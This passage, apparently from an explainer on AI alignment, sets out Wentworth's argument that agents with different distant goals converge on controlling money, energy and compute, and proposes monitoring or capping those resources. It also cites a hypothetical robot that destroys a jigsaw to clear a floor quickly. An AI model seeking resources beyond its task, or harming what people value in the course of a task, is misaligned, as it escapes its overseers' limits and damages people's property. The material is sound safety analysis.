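### Why different agents want the same variables

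A requirement could also target the variables that agents are likely to want to control whatever their goals are. Wentworth argues that abstraction helps to identify these variables. Since only a summary of a system matters at a distance, an agent whose goals concern distant things has a reason to control the summary but not the details. For example, one person may use a computer to play music and another to run a payroll. Both need to control whether its transistors are on or off, but not their exact voltages.

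The same argument applies to the distant future. In a strategy game, players can move their units and rebuild their bases, so the exact position of each unit hardly matters an hour later. Whether players plan to attack, defend or explore, their options at that point depend mainly on how many resources they have. Agents with very different goals may therefore compete for the same few high-level variables, such as money, energy and computing power.

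Agents won't always compete, because they may want the same variable to have the same value. The music lover and the payroll clerk both want the electricity to stay on. Agents are more likely to conflict over things that one can have only if another doesn't, such as limited computing time. The argument also assumes that the agents' goals concern distant things, so it hardly applies to an agent that wants only to finish the task in front of it.

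If the argument is right, engineers could monitor a system's money, energy and computing power without first working out its goal, which would avoid much of the pointers problem. For instance, they could require that a system never obtain more computing power than its task needs. Such limits would not protect things that matter to people but are useless to the system. The robot, for example, gained nothing by controlling the jigsaw, and destroyed it only because that was the quickest way to clear the floor.
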